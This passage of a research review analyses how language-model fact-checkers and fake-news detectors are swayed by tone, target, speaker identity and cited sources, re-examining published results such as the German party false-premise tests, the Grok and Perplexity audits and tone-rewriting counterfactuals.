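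The results for single targets vary widely. P-Stance has only two labels, so doubling RStd gives the recall gap. For tweets about Joe Biden, the gap was about 1 point with GPT-3.5 and 5 points with LLaMA-2, while for tweets about Donald Trump it was 22 and 32 points. These differences might come from the models' attitudes to the two men or from the way people write about them. If Trump's critics use more sarcasm than his supporters, for example, their tweets will be harder to classify.

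### Whether a larger lean means worse performance

Across 97 groups of results, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between Bias-SSC and F1 and of −0.53 between Bias-TPB and F1. They take this as a reason to reduce bias. The correlations are weak evidence that the bias does harm, because the two measures are calculated from the same recalls, so each limits the other. If average recall over two labels is 95%, the most unequal result possible is 100% and 90%, an RStd of 5. If the average is 60%, the recalls can be 100% and 20%, an RStd of 40. Accurate models therefore can't have a large RStd, and some negative correlation would appear even if tone and target had no influence.

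The 97 groups are not independent either. They reuse the same models and datasets, and one table in the paper lists identical results for P-Stance and Sem16. The reported p-values, both below 0.0001, are therefore too low.

A model can also show little bias and still perform very badly. On Sem16 tweets about atheism, GPT-3.5 had an RStd of only 5.8 and an F1 score of 27.5, both by far its lowest for any target in that dataset. It was about equally bad at every label, which counts as unbiased on this measure. A more convincing test of whether bias does harm would be to reduce it and check whether accuracy improves. Li and colleagues attempted this with a network that corrects the model's answers.

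### False premises about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested models on the positions of political parties, a task closer to judging veracity. They took 38 policy statements on which German parties had declared their views before the 2024 European election and turned them into loaded questions with false premises. One question was whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, did not favour permanent border controls between EU member states. The AfD supports such controls, so a good answer rejects the premise.

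Seven annotators read the replies of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o rejected 60.5% of false premises about the AfD, compared with 39.9% for the left-wing Die Linke and 26% for each of the two parties nearer the centre. Llama rejected slightly more premises about Die Linke than about the AfD, and Mistral rejected few about any party.

Prejudice against the AfD is one possible explanation. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, found a bias against right-wing conservative parties when they had models vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions. But Lachenmaier and colleagues leave the cause open. Die Linke's rate was also high, and GPT-4o may simply imitate people's tendency to challenge statements on controversial subjects.

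Differences in knowledge are a third explanation, and probably account for much of the difference. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly, six times per position, whether a party held it. They describe GPT-4o's knowledge of the four parties as comparable, but their detailed percentages imply that the parties differed widely in how many of their loaded questions concerned positions GPT-4o got right all six times.

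| Party | False premises rejected | Questions on positions GPT-4o got right six times out of six | Of these, premise rejected in all three replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 69% | 57% |
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 49% | 52% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 26.0% | 31% | 50% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26.1% | 26% | 46% |

The rejection rates closely follow how well GPT-4o knew the parties' positions. Among positions it knew well, the rejection rate was only 7 points higher for the AfD than for the SPD, though this counts only questions on which all three replies rejected the premise. GPT-4o may still have treated the AfD differently where its knowledge was weak. There, all three replies rejected the premise for 25% of AfD questions, compared with at most 8% for any other party, but that 25% is only six of 24 questions.

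All the premises in this analysis were false, so rejecting them was always correct. GPT-4o's high rejection rate for the AfD could mean that it was better at spotting errors about that party, or that it disputed any claim about it. Replies to true premises would help distinguish these explanations. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected such replies but did not analyse them.

### Assistants that people already use

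The largest audit of deployed assistants is *@Grok Is This True* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests from February to September 2025, in which users of the social network X asked the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts. The account is the speaker, not the target, so this is only weak evidence of how the assistants treat claims *about* Republicans.

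The finding also does not show that the assistants are biased against Republican speakers. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people produced the same pattern in earlier work, so the posts themselves may differ in accuracy. The posts are also not a random sample, because users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, describe the finding as observational. In their own experiments, they vary a poster's party only on politically neutral claims, because otherwise the effect of party could be confused with the effect of the claim's content.

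Separating bias from accuracy requires the correct label for each post. *@Grok Is This True* compares the assistants with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A hundred posts are too few for a comparison by party, because even with 50 posts for each, chance alone could shift each party's agreement rate by about 14 points in either direction.

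The two assistants also agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one assistant must have been wrong in those cases, so they would be good cases to check for differences by target. The news outlet Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests to Grok, along with Grok's median reply. Someone could sort these posts by target too, although such heavily disputed posts are not typical.

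Other audits test only false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false claims to 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. These audits measure recall only for fake items, so they can't reveal a recall gap. A chatbot that rejected everything it read about Russia would get a perfect score on the Russian questions.

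### Differences in difficulty and base rate

Comparing recall is fairer than comparing how often a model labels items "fake", because recall is calculated separately for real and fake items. Li and colleagues checked that uneven label counts did not distort their measure, Bias-SSC. It was 27.3 when they drew equal numbers of each label from Sem16, compared with 27.1 originally.

Base rates can still affect recall through the judge's reasoning. Suppose that 80% of stories about Mayor Lang and 20% of stories about Mayor Moss are fake. A careful judge can correctly identify half of the real stories and half of the fake ones about each mayor, and has to guess the rest. The most accurate guess is "fake" for Lang and "real" for Moss. The judge then catches all the fake stories about Lang but labels half of the real ones fake, and the reverse happens with Moss. Bias-TPB is 25, about as high as GPT-3.5's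 on Sem16, and accuracy is 90%. If the judge ignored the names and tossed a coin for the remaining stories, Bias-TPB would be about 0 and accuracy would drop to 75%. A high Bias-TPB can therefore result from making the best use of limited information.

Differences in difficulty are a harder problem, as the German results illustrate. Fact-checkers have debunked many false stories about presidents, and a model may remember them, but they may never have checked a false story about a mayor. Real and fake stories about the same person can also differ in difficulty, and this alone produces a recall gap. Researchers can compare items of similar length, date and topic, but this removes only the differences they think to measure. Counterfactual variants avoid most of these problems.

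## Experiments that change the tone and keep the facts

In January 2026, Tahmasebi and colleagues published an experiment in which a language model rewrote all the articles in the PolitiFact and GossipCop test sets in a positive, negative or neutral tone, with an instruction not to change any facts. They then compared detectors' verdicts on the originals and these counterfactual versions.

### Making real news negative and fake news positive

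Tahmasebi and colleagues expected positive articles to look real and negative ones to look fake, so they made the test hard by using negative versions of all the real articles and positive versions of all the fake ones.

The experiment tested four detectors. RoBERTa was trained on the original training articles. SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, was also trained on versions in other writing styles, which should make it less dependent on style. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B classified the articles zero-shot. The scores are macro-F1.

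| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | Loss | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 | 59.82 | 21.51 | 74.05 | 57.96 | 16.09 |
| SheepDog | 89.92 | 78.44 | 11.48 | 77.08 | 70.64 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.66 | 67.74 | 4.92 | 54.38 | 50.41 | 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.40 | 53.25 | 5.15 | 46.82 | 41.35 | 5.47 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors are less robust than the zero-shot models. However, the zero-shot models' scores had less room to fall, because random guessing would score about 50 on these balanced test sets and Llama started at only 54 on GossipCop.

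### How each tone changed Llama's verdicts

To find out which tone was hardest, Tahmasebi and colleagues gave Llama all three versions of every test article and counted the flips. The following percentages come from their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 real and 792 fake test articles.

| Version | All articles called fake | Real articles called real | Fake articles called fake | Flip rate | Macro-F1 |
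|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9% | 79.9% | 33.7% | – | 54.4 |
| Positive | 53.0% | 49.4% | 55.3% | 31.6% | 52.3 |
| Negative | 59.1% | 45.6% | 63.8% | 39.9% | 54.3 |
| Neutral | 22.9% | 79.5% | 25.4% | 22.0% | 48.7 |

Llama called about twice as many articles fake when their tone was emotional. The share it called fake rose by 26 percentage points with a positive tone and by 32 with a negative one, but fell by only 4 with a neutral tone. F1 can miss large changes in verdicts. It barely changed for the negative versions, although 40% of the verdicts did, because Llama caught many more fake articles but wrongly rejected about as many more real ones.

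Tahmasebi and colleagues describe the result as a strong bias towards calling neutral news real. That is true when neutral versions are compared with emotional ones. When both are compared with the originals, the main effect is that emotional writing looks fake. The study does not report the originals' tone, but many may already have been fairly neutral, which would leave little emotion for the neutral rewriting to remove.

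Neutral tone had a small effect, almost entirely on fake articles. Llama identified 25.4% of them, down from 33.7%, but recognised real articles about as often as before, so the neutral versions had the lowest F1 score.

On PolitiFact, neutral rewriting hardly changed the number of articles Llama called fake. It called 22 of the 90 originals fake and 21 of the neutral versions, compared with 37 of the positive versions and 43 of the negative ones. Yet 19 verdicts changed between the original and neutral versions, ten towards "real" and nine towards "fake". Llama correctly identified six fewer fake articles and five fewer real ones. Neutral rewriting seems to have removed useful information more than it made Llama lean towards "real", although the numbers are small.

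These counts also change how the earlier test should be interpreted. Llama tends to label positive articles as fake, as well as negative ones, so giving the fake articles a positive tone helped it to identify them. On GossipCop, this offset much of the damage to its verdicts on real articles. F1 fell by only 4 points in that test, but the counts imply that about 35% of verdicts changed. The small loss is therefore poor evidence that zero-shot models are robust to changes of tone.

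The PolitiFact results also contain a discrepancy. Combining Llama's verdicts on negative real articles and positive fake ones gives an F1 score of 63.1, not the reported 67.7, which would make the loss 9.6 points instead of 4.9.

Human readers may react to emotional news in a similar way. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) showed about 180 Americans political news that language models had rewritten with neutral or extreme sentiment and with balanced or one-sided framing. Readers found the versions with extreme sentiment less trustworthy, though this does not mean they judged them false. Khatiwada and colleagues describe the effects of sentiment as minimal compared with those of framing.

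### Why trained detectors can react differently

SheepDog goes against the general lean towards calling neutral news real. It labelled about 48% of the original PolitiFact articles fake, but 64% of the neutral versions. On GossipCop, it labelled about 95% of all neutral versions fake and correctly labelled only 7% of the neutral versions of real articles. This is surprising because SheepDog's training included neutral rewrites of both real and fake articles, and the cause is unclear.

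Guo and colleagues (October 2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express joy, happiness, sadness or anger, rather than a general positive or negative tone. They tested SheepDog, a new detector of their own, ARG (which combines the text with explanations from a language model) and ENDEF (Zhu and colleagues' method for reducing the influence of names). The table gives accuracy in percent.

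| Dataset | Detector | Original | Joyful | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | SheepDog | 88.8 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| PolitiFact | ARG | 85.6 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| PolitiFact | ENDEF | 88.9 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| GossipCop | SheepDog | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| GossipCop | ARG | 73.2 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| GossipCop | ENDEF | 68.0 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
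| LUN | SheepDog | 92.6 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| LUN | ARG | 85.4 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 78.9 |
| LUN | ENDEF | 77.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

On PolitiFact, joyful and happy versions of the articles reduced every detector's accuracy more than angry ones did. SheepDog lost 17 points on happy versions and fewer than 5 on angry ones. But with only 90 articles, small differences may be noise. SheepDog's scores for joyful and happy versions differ by more than 4 points, even though the two emotions are nearly the same.

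SheepDog's accuracy on GossipCop hardly changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that rewriting changes celebrity news less because it is already so emotional. But ARG lost about 6 points on angry versions and ENDEF about 6 on happy ones, so this can't be the whole explanation. ARG and ENDEF might have lost even more without the background text they received, which GPT-4o had written from the original article.

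Accuracy does not show whether a tone made articles look real or fake, but ENDEF's F1 scores make it possible to work this out. For happy versions of GossipCop articles, its F1 score was 42.55 and its accuracy 61.81%. With equal numbers of real and fake articles, macro-F1 can't be that far below accuracy, so the F1 score must be for one label. It is probably the score for "fake", because Guo and colleagues code fake articles as 1 and standard software calculates F1 for that label. If $c$ is the number of fake articles caught and $E$ the total number of errors, then

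$$F1 = \frac{2c}{2c + E}$$

The accuracy implies 605 errors, so $c$ is 224. ENDEF caught 51% of the fake articles in their original versions and 28% in their happy versions. The same calculation for every dataset and emotion gives the share of all articles that ENDEF called fake.

| Dataset | Original | Joyful | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 46% | 28% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
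| GossipCop | 33% | 19% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| LUN | 34% | 57% | 50% | 47% | 66% |

On PolitiFact and GossipCop, cheerful articles looked more real and angry ones more fake, which is the pattern that Tahmasebi and colleagues originally expected. On LUN, every emotion made articles look more fake. LUN's real articles come from news agencies and newspapers, so a detector trained on them could easily learn that real news is unemotional. (If the F1 scores are for "real" instead, all these directions reverse.)

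ENDEF therefore seems to have learned a different link between tone and truth from each dataset. This might also explain RoBERTa's large losses. If RoBERTa had learned from PolitiFact and GossipCop that positive articles tend to be real, it would do worst on negative real articles and positive fake ones.

### Whether the rewriting kept the facts

These comparisons are fair only if the rewritten articles assert the same facts as the originals. If a rewrite changes a quotation in a real article, the new version may be false, so "fake" may be the right verdict.

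Tahmasebi and colleagues had one expert check 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles, ten for each tone. The facts were intact in all ten neutral versions but in only seven of the ten negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations to sound negative. Ten articles per tone is a very small sample, and even if a quarter of all neutral versions contained a changed fact, a random ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

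They also had Llama 3.1 8B make the same checks. Its agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that the model was not yet reliable enough to replace human checking.

Changes to the facts probably do not explain most of the effect of tone on Llama's verdicts. Such changes could make a real article false, but they would not usually make a fake article look more fake. Yet the share of fake GossipCop articles that Llama labelled fake rose from 34% to 64% when their tone became negative, about as large a change as among real articles.

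Another check on PolitiFact supports this. Tahmasebi and colleagues had the model rewrite the positive and negative versions in a neutral tone. Llama's F1 score on these articles was within 2 points of its score on neutral versions made directly from the originals. If changed facts had caused the extra "fake" verdicts, the second rewrite would not have undone them, because the model could not restore the facts without the original article.

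It is less clear whether other rewritten datasets kept the facts. Guo and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o to keep them. They read some of the results and found the main claims generally intact, but give no figures. In Khatiwada and colleagues' study, the models removed the quotations from some articles without being asked to. Losing a quotation removes a detail that a detector might use, even though it does not make the article false.

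Wan and colleagues ran a larger check for *Truth over Tricks*. Three annotators saw 100 pairs of original and rewritten texts, mixed with 100 pairs of unrelated texts, and decided whether each pair described the same fact. On average, 91.2% of their answers matched the expected ones. That figure may overstate how many rewrites kept the facts, because unrelated texts are easy to recognise. If the annotators got all the unrelated pairs right, they found the same facts in only about 82% of the rewritten pairs. The sample also covered several kinds of rewriting, including one that turned a sentence into a full news story and often invented details, so the figure for changes of tone alone may be higher.

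### Separating tone from machine style

When a language model rewrites an article to change its tone, it also replaces the author's phrasing with its own, and a detector may react to the new phrasing.

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. On an extended version of GossipCop, a large RoBERTa model recognised 80.9% of the real articles written by people, but only 24.2% of real articles paraphrased by ChatGPT. The training data contained no machine-written real news, so the detector could learn to treat machine style as a sign of fake news. Adding paraphrased real articles to the training data raised the share of such articles it recognised to 90.7%.

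In the same data, ChatGPT's fake articles used fewer positive and negative opinion words than articles by people, so a detector could confuse machine style with a calm tone.

Machine style can also make fake news look real. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) found that detectors identified machine-written fake news more precisely when their training data excluded human-written fake news. It concludes that machine-written articles resemble genuine news more closely than human-written fakes do, so detectors trained on all three are more likely to confuse machine-written articles with genuine news. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the detector's training data.

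Machine-written style is unlikely to explain why emotion had such a large effect on Llama's judgements. The neutral GossipCop articles were also machine-written, and the instructions for the three versions differed only in the tone requested. Llama labelled 23% of the neutral versions fake, compared with 53% of the positive and 59% of the negative ones. A model's emotional writing might sound more artificial than its neutral writing, but this difference would have to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

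The small difference between original and neutral articles is much harder to interpret. A neutral tone might make articles look more real while machine style makes them look more fake, or machine style alone might cause the difference. Testing these explanations would require a paraphrased version that keeps the original tone, which Tahmasebi and colleagues did not include.

Wan and colleagues come closest to providing this control. They made several other kinds of rewrite besides the positive and negative versions of their items, and had Llama 3 8B judge them all zero-shot.

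| Rewriting | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | – |
| Simple or complex words | 56.9% | 1.9 |
| Formal or informal style | 56.4% | 2.4 |
| General rewriting | 54.8% | 4.0 |
| As if by a young or old author | 53.8% | 5.0 |
| As if by a male or female author | 53.6% | 5.2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 52.6% | 6.2 |

Emotional rewriting reduced accuracy the most, but not by much. A good part of the loss seems to come from rewriting itself. In the versions by imagined authors, annotators could not tell which age or gender the model was trying to imitate, so these texts were probably close to plain paraphrases, yet they still reduced accuracy by about 5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the rewriting model often refused to reproduce false items when it had to imitate an author, and general rewriting included the invented news stories.

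This is consistent with the large effect of emotion on Llama 3.1's verdicts. The GossipCop results show that tone can change 40% of verdicts and leave the overall score almost the same. Wan and colleagues report accuracy for these tests, not the number of changed verdicts, so their controls can't show how often tone changed a verdict.

Their results suggest that trained detectors can use almost any consistent difference in wording as a shortcut, not just tone. Reversing the link between tone and label cut the DeBERTa detector's accuracy to 19.2%. The same procedure cut it to 6.4% with simple and complex words, and to 11.2% with different kinds of general rewriting. When the rewriting was unrelated to the label, detectors' accuracy changed only slightly.

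Wan and colleagues also ran a test without machine-written text. They sorted existing items by tone and trained the detector mostly on combinations such as negative fake items and positive real ones, then tested it on the opposite combinations. Accuracy was lower than with a random training sample of the same size on 13 of the 16 datasets. It fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on the Twitter rumours in Pheme, but rose from 47.6% to 57.1% on GossipCop. These individual results are very uncertain because the test sets contained only 8 to 51 items, and existing items with different tones also differ in their facts. Even so, the overall pattern suggests that detectors can learn to use tone even when none of the text is machine-written.

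### Tone changes that nobody asked for

A paraphrase may change the tone of a text even when it is supposed to keep it. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had GPT, Llama and an older model, Pegasus, paraphrase COVID-19 news and the statements in LIAR, without asking for any particular tone. They then tested 17 trained detectors on the paraphrases.

On the COVID-19 items, paraphrasing lowered every detector's F1, by 0.8 to 4.8 points with GPT and by 3.1 to 6.8 with Pegasus. On LIAR, where the detectors had to choose among six labels, F1 did not change consistently, and most scores were between 20 and 25 even on the original statements.

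To see whether tone might be responsible, Das and Dodge scored each text for positive sentiment $P$ and negative sentiment $N$, from 0 to 1, and calculated

$$S = (P_{\text{human}} - N_{\text{human}}) - (P_{\text{model}} - N_{\text{model}})$$

A positive $S$ means that the paraphrase is more negative than the original. The difference was larger than 0.5 in either direction for 6.9% of GPT's paraphrases of COVID-19 items, and larger than 1 for 0.45%. Many of these paraphrases also had a high BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. A high BERTScore therefore doesn't guarantee that the tone is unchanged, so researchers who use a paraphrase as a control should measure its tone separately.

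The conference version of the study, *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, gives this finding more prominence and describes the shifted samples as "many". But there is little evidence that the shifts caused the detectors' errors. Das and Dodge examined a fake item that BERT, a small language model, had correctly classified as fake. Llama's paraphrase changed the item's sentiment scores from 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive to 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive, and BERT classified the paraphrase as true. One example can't show that tone was the reason, and Das and Dodge say a fuller study is needed. A simple next step would be to check whether detectors make more errors on the 6.9% of paraphrases whose tone shifted than on the rest.

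### The models tested so far

None of these studies tested how tone affects the verdicts of a leading 2026 model. The zero-shot results come from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite articles and supply background text, but not to judge the articles.

The models also had to judge each article without looking anything up. A newer model with more information about the events, or the ability to search for evidence, would have less need to rely on tone. It might still rely on tone when it finds no evidence, and its general accuracy would not show whether it did. Repeating the flip counts with a current model, on recent articles and with a paraphrased control, would test this directly.

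## Experiments that change the name or the speaker

Counterfactual variants can also change who is involved in a claim. In the flood fund example, a variant could replace the target (Mayor Lang), the speaker (Councillor Reed) or, if the article cited one, a source such as the city auditor. Each change tests something different.

| What changes | Example | Can the correct verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
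| Target | Mayor Lang becomes Mayor Moss | Yes, because Moss may not have spent the money |
| Speaker | Councillor Reed becomes a line cook | No, unless the claim is about the speaker |
| Cited source | "a resident" becomes "the city auditor" | No, but a good source makes the claim more likely to be true |

Only a change of target tests the target-prior shortcut directly, but most published experiments change the speaker or the source.

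### The speaker's gender

In August 2026, Chalehchaleh and colleagues published a test of whether a speaker's gender affects verdicts on LIAR statements. They gave six models each of the 8,243 statements in three versions, with a neutral, male or female form of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". The models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 12B, Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B, all small or old by current standards.

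The models gave inconsistent verdicts on between 9.8% (Qwen-3) and 35.1% (Llama-3.2) of statements, judging one version differently from the other two. Flip rates between two versions were lower, from 5.8% to 23.6%, because when three true-or-false verdicts disagree, exactly two of the three pairs differ. The share of inconsistent statements is therefore always 1.5 times the average flip rate.

A flip rate measures instability and not direction. Let $a$ be the share of statements that go from "false" to "true" when a male title becomes female, and $b$ the share that go the other way. Then

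$$\text{flip rate} = a + b \qquad \text{net change} = a - b$$

For Llama-3.2, the flip rate was 23.6%, but the net change was only 2.2 points because the verdicts that changed in one direction ($a$, 12.9%) mostly cancelled out those that changed in the other ($b$, 10.7%).

The net changes were small in every model. Gemma-3 and the two Llama models called statements false more often when the speaker was a man than when the speaker was a woman, by 2.2 or 2.3 points. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 did so more often when the speaker was a woman, by less than 1 point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference. The largest difference between any two versions was 3.3 points, for Gemma-3 with neutral and male titles. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was at most 0.17, below the 0.2 conventionally considered small.

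Llama 3.1 8B was also tested in Tahmasebi and colleagues' experiment on tone, where the share of GossipCop articles it classified as fake rose by 26 to 32 points after emotional rewriting. The speaker's gender shifted its verdicts on LIAR by 2.3 points. The datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tone affects this model's verdicts far more than the speaker's gender does.

Some of the flips may not be errors. The examples that Chalehchaleh and colleagues print include the statement "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" and a former president's claim to have been accurate throughout the campaign. Whether these are true depends on who is speaking, and the second example uses the title "Former Female President", although the United States has never had a female president. The gendered titles are also mostly artificial, since the original title was neutral for 7,681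 of the statements. A phrase such as "Male Judge" is odd enough that a model might react to the oddness rather than the gender.

Five of the six models were less consistent on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8.0 points. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that gender has more influence when a claim contains no sign that it is false. A simpler explanation is that the models were less certain about true statements, which would also produce more random flips.

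Random flips in a model's verdicts matter even if they favour nobody, because readers act on those verdicts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), a chatbot's verdict changed people's trust in a headline even when the verdict was wrong.

### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran every prompt five times with different random seeds, but they do not report how often the verdict changed between two runs of the same prompt. They could calculate this rate from their existing runs. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the flips were due to gender rather than random variation.

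The floor could be high. Suppose a model answers "false" with probability $p$ when the speaker is a man and $q$ when the speaker is a woman. The expected flip rate for that statement is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average rerun flip rate of the two versions. Only $(p-q)^2$ comes from gender. A model that gave its preferred verdict 86% of the time on every statement, whatever the speaker's gender, would have a flip rate of 24%, as high as Llama-3.2's.

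By the same formula, if gender raised the probability of "false" by 10 points on every statement, the flip rate would rise by only 1 point, while the net change would be 10 points. With randomly sampled verdicts, the flip rate can therefore be large when gender has no effect and barely rise when gender has a moderate effect. The net change is better evidence because random flips tend to cancel out, although opposite effects on different statements can cancel out too.

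The results for GPT-4.1 Mini suggest that the titles caused at least some of the flips. Its verdict on the neutral version was the odd one out for 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male version and 3.5% for the female one. If the flips were only noise, these three figures would be about equal. They imply a flip rate of 6.5% between male and female titles and of 10% to 11% between neutral and gendered ones, so even if every male-female flip were noise, about 4 percentage points would remain unexplained. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent. In most of the other models, each version was the odd one out about equally often, as expected from noise.

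AlDahoul and Zaki measured the floor directly, though only as a by-product. In October 2026 they submitted the same true-or-false prompts to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 twice, and the two runs agreed on 96% to 97% of verdicts. A flip rate of 3% or 4% after a change of name or speaker would therefore not be evidence that the change affected these models' verdicts. The floor may be higher or lower for the smaller models in the gender study.

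Rerunning a model measures only the randomness in how it chooses its words. Even without that randomness, a trivial edit can change the verdict when the model rates "true" and "false" as almost equally likely. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore also changed details that can't bear on the truth of a claim, such as the poster's star sign or favourite colour. In one comparison, further training changed a model's reaction to a colour emoji by roughly 1 percentage point, as much as it changed the reaction to the poster's job. Without such a control, a study could easily mistake an effect of this size for bias.

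### The speaker's job and party

The main experiment by AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether models are more likely to judge a claim false when the speaker has a lower-status job. They attached PolitiFact claims to invented social media accounts and changed only the job, for example from accountant to line cook. They left out first-person claims, which avoids one of the problems with the gender study. With open models, they read the probabilities of "true" and "false" directly, so sampling could not flip the verdict.

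OLMo-2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave different verdicts for a lower-status and a higher-status job in about 2% of cases, well below the flip rates in the gender study. The model, prompts and changed feature all differed from that study's, but the lower rate is consistent with the suspicion that many of the gender flips were noise.

AlDahoul and Zaki also compared versions of OLMo-2 from before and after it was trained to act as a chatbot. The earlier version called claims by lower-status posters false less often, by 0.9 points. In the final version, the verdicts were balanced, but the underlying probabilities leaned very slightly towards suspicion. The change was reliable across several sets of claims but was less than 1 percentage point.

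Measurements inside the model suggest how this happened. Both versions represented the poster's job equally clearly, but in the earlier one the direction for "lower-status job" pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (a cosine of −0.24, where 0 would mean the two were unrelated). Fine-tuning on example conversations removed this opposition. Training can thus change what a model infers from a person's identity without changing how well it recognises that identity. If the same is true of politicians, a model could gain or lose a bias against one without learning anything new about them.

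The shift towards suspicion appeared in the two models trained with the open method Tülu-3, but not in models trained by Meta, Alibaba or Mistral. AlDahoul and Zaki also found no such shift in seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they tested on 800 claims. In these seven, the share of "false" verdicts was between 0 and 1.1 percentage points lower for lower-status posters than for higher-status ones.

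One-word verdicts may be too coarse a measure for these models. When an account's profile mentioned two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false, the models that rated the new claim's likelihood of being false from 0 to 100 raised their ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, so it is not surprising that a job hardly affects them either.

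In a smaller analysis of party, AlDahoul and Zaki labelled the posters of 552 politically neutral claims "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Training shifted the judgements of Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B against Republicans relative to Democrats, by the equivalent of about 1 and 2.5 percentage points respectively. It shifted OLMo-2's judgements about 1 point the other way. These figures measure the effect of training, not how biased the final models were. Because the claims were neutral, the analysis also did not test how the models judge a Republican's claim about a Democrat.

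The speaker's name can affect accuracy scores in ordinary tests too. When DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of fact-checks, their prompt also named whoever had made the statement. The scores therefore include any effect of the name, and removing it from the prompt would show how large that effect is.

### The author's nationality

Effects are larger when the speaker's identity conflicts with the opinion expressed. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short texts on 24 controversial topics. The models then rated how much they agreed with each text under ten descriptions of its author, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model.

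All four models agreed less with texts when the supposed author was Chinese. Compared with texts that had no named author, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points over all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged the texts against the views expected from the author's country, which is a more likely explanation than dislike of Chinese people. Deepseek Reasoner gave a text supporting Taiwanese independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", with the reasoning that a Chinese author should be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a text in favour of universal public healthcare dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was American.

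This is a stereotype, and it would do harm if models also applied it when judging whether news is true. A model might judge a Chinese dissident's accurate report false simply because it contradicts the Chinese government. But the models rated agreement with opinions, which have no correct label, rather than truth. The mismatch between author and opinion may matter much less when a text reports a checkable event.

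### Cited sources and hearsay

A cited source can influence a model much more than anything about the speaker. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" had endorsed a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. By comparison, a harmless factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers in the open models.

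Open models followed the note least often when it was worded as a hedged suggestion and most often when it was attributed to a "verified source". Most models also deferred more to the source than to a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

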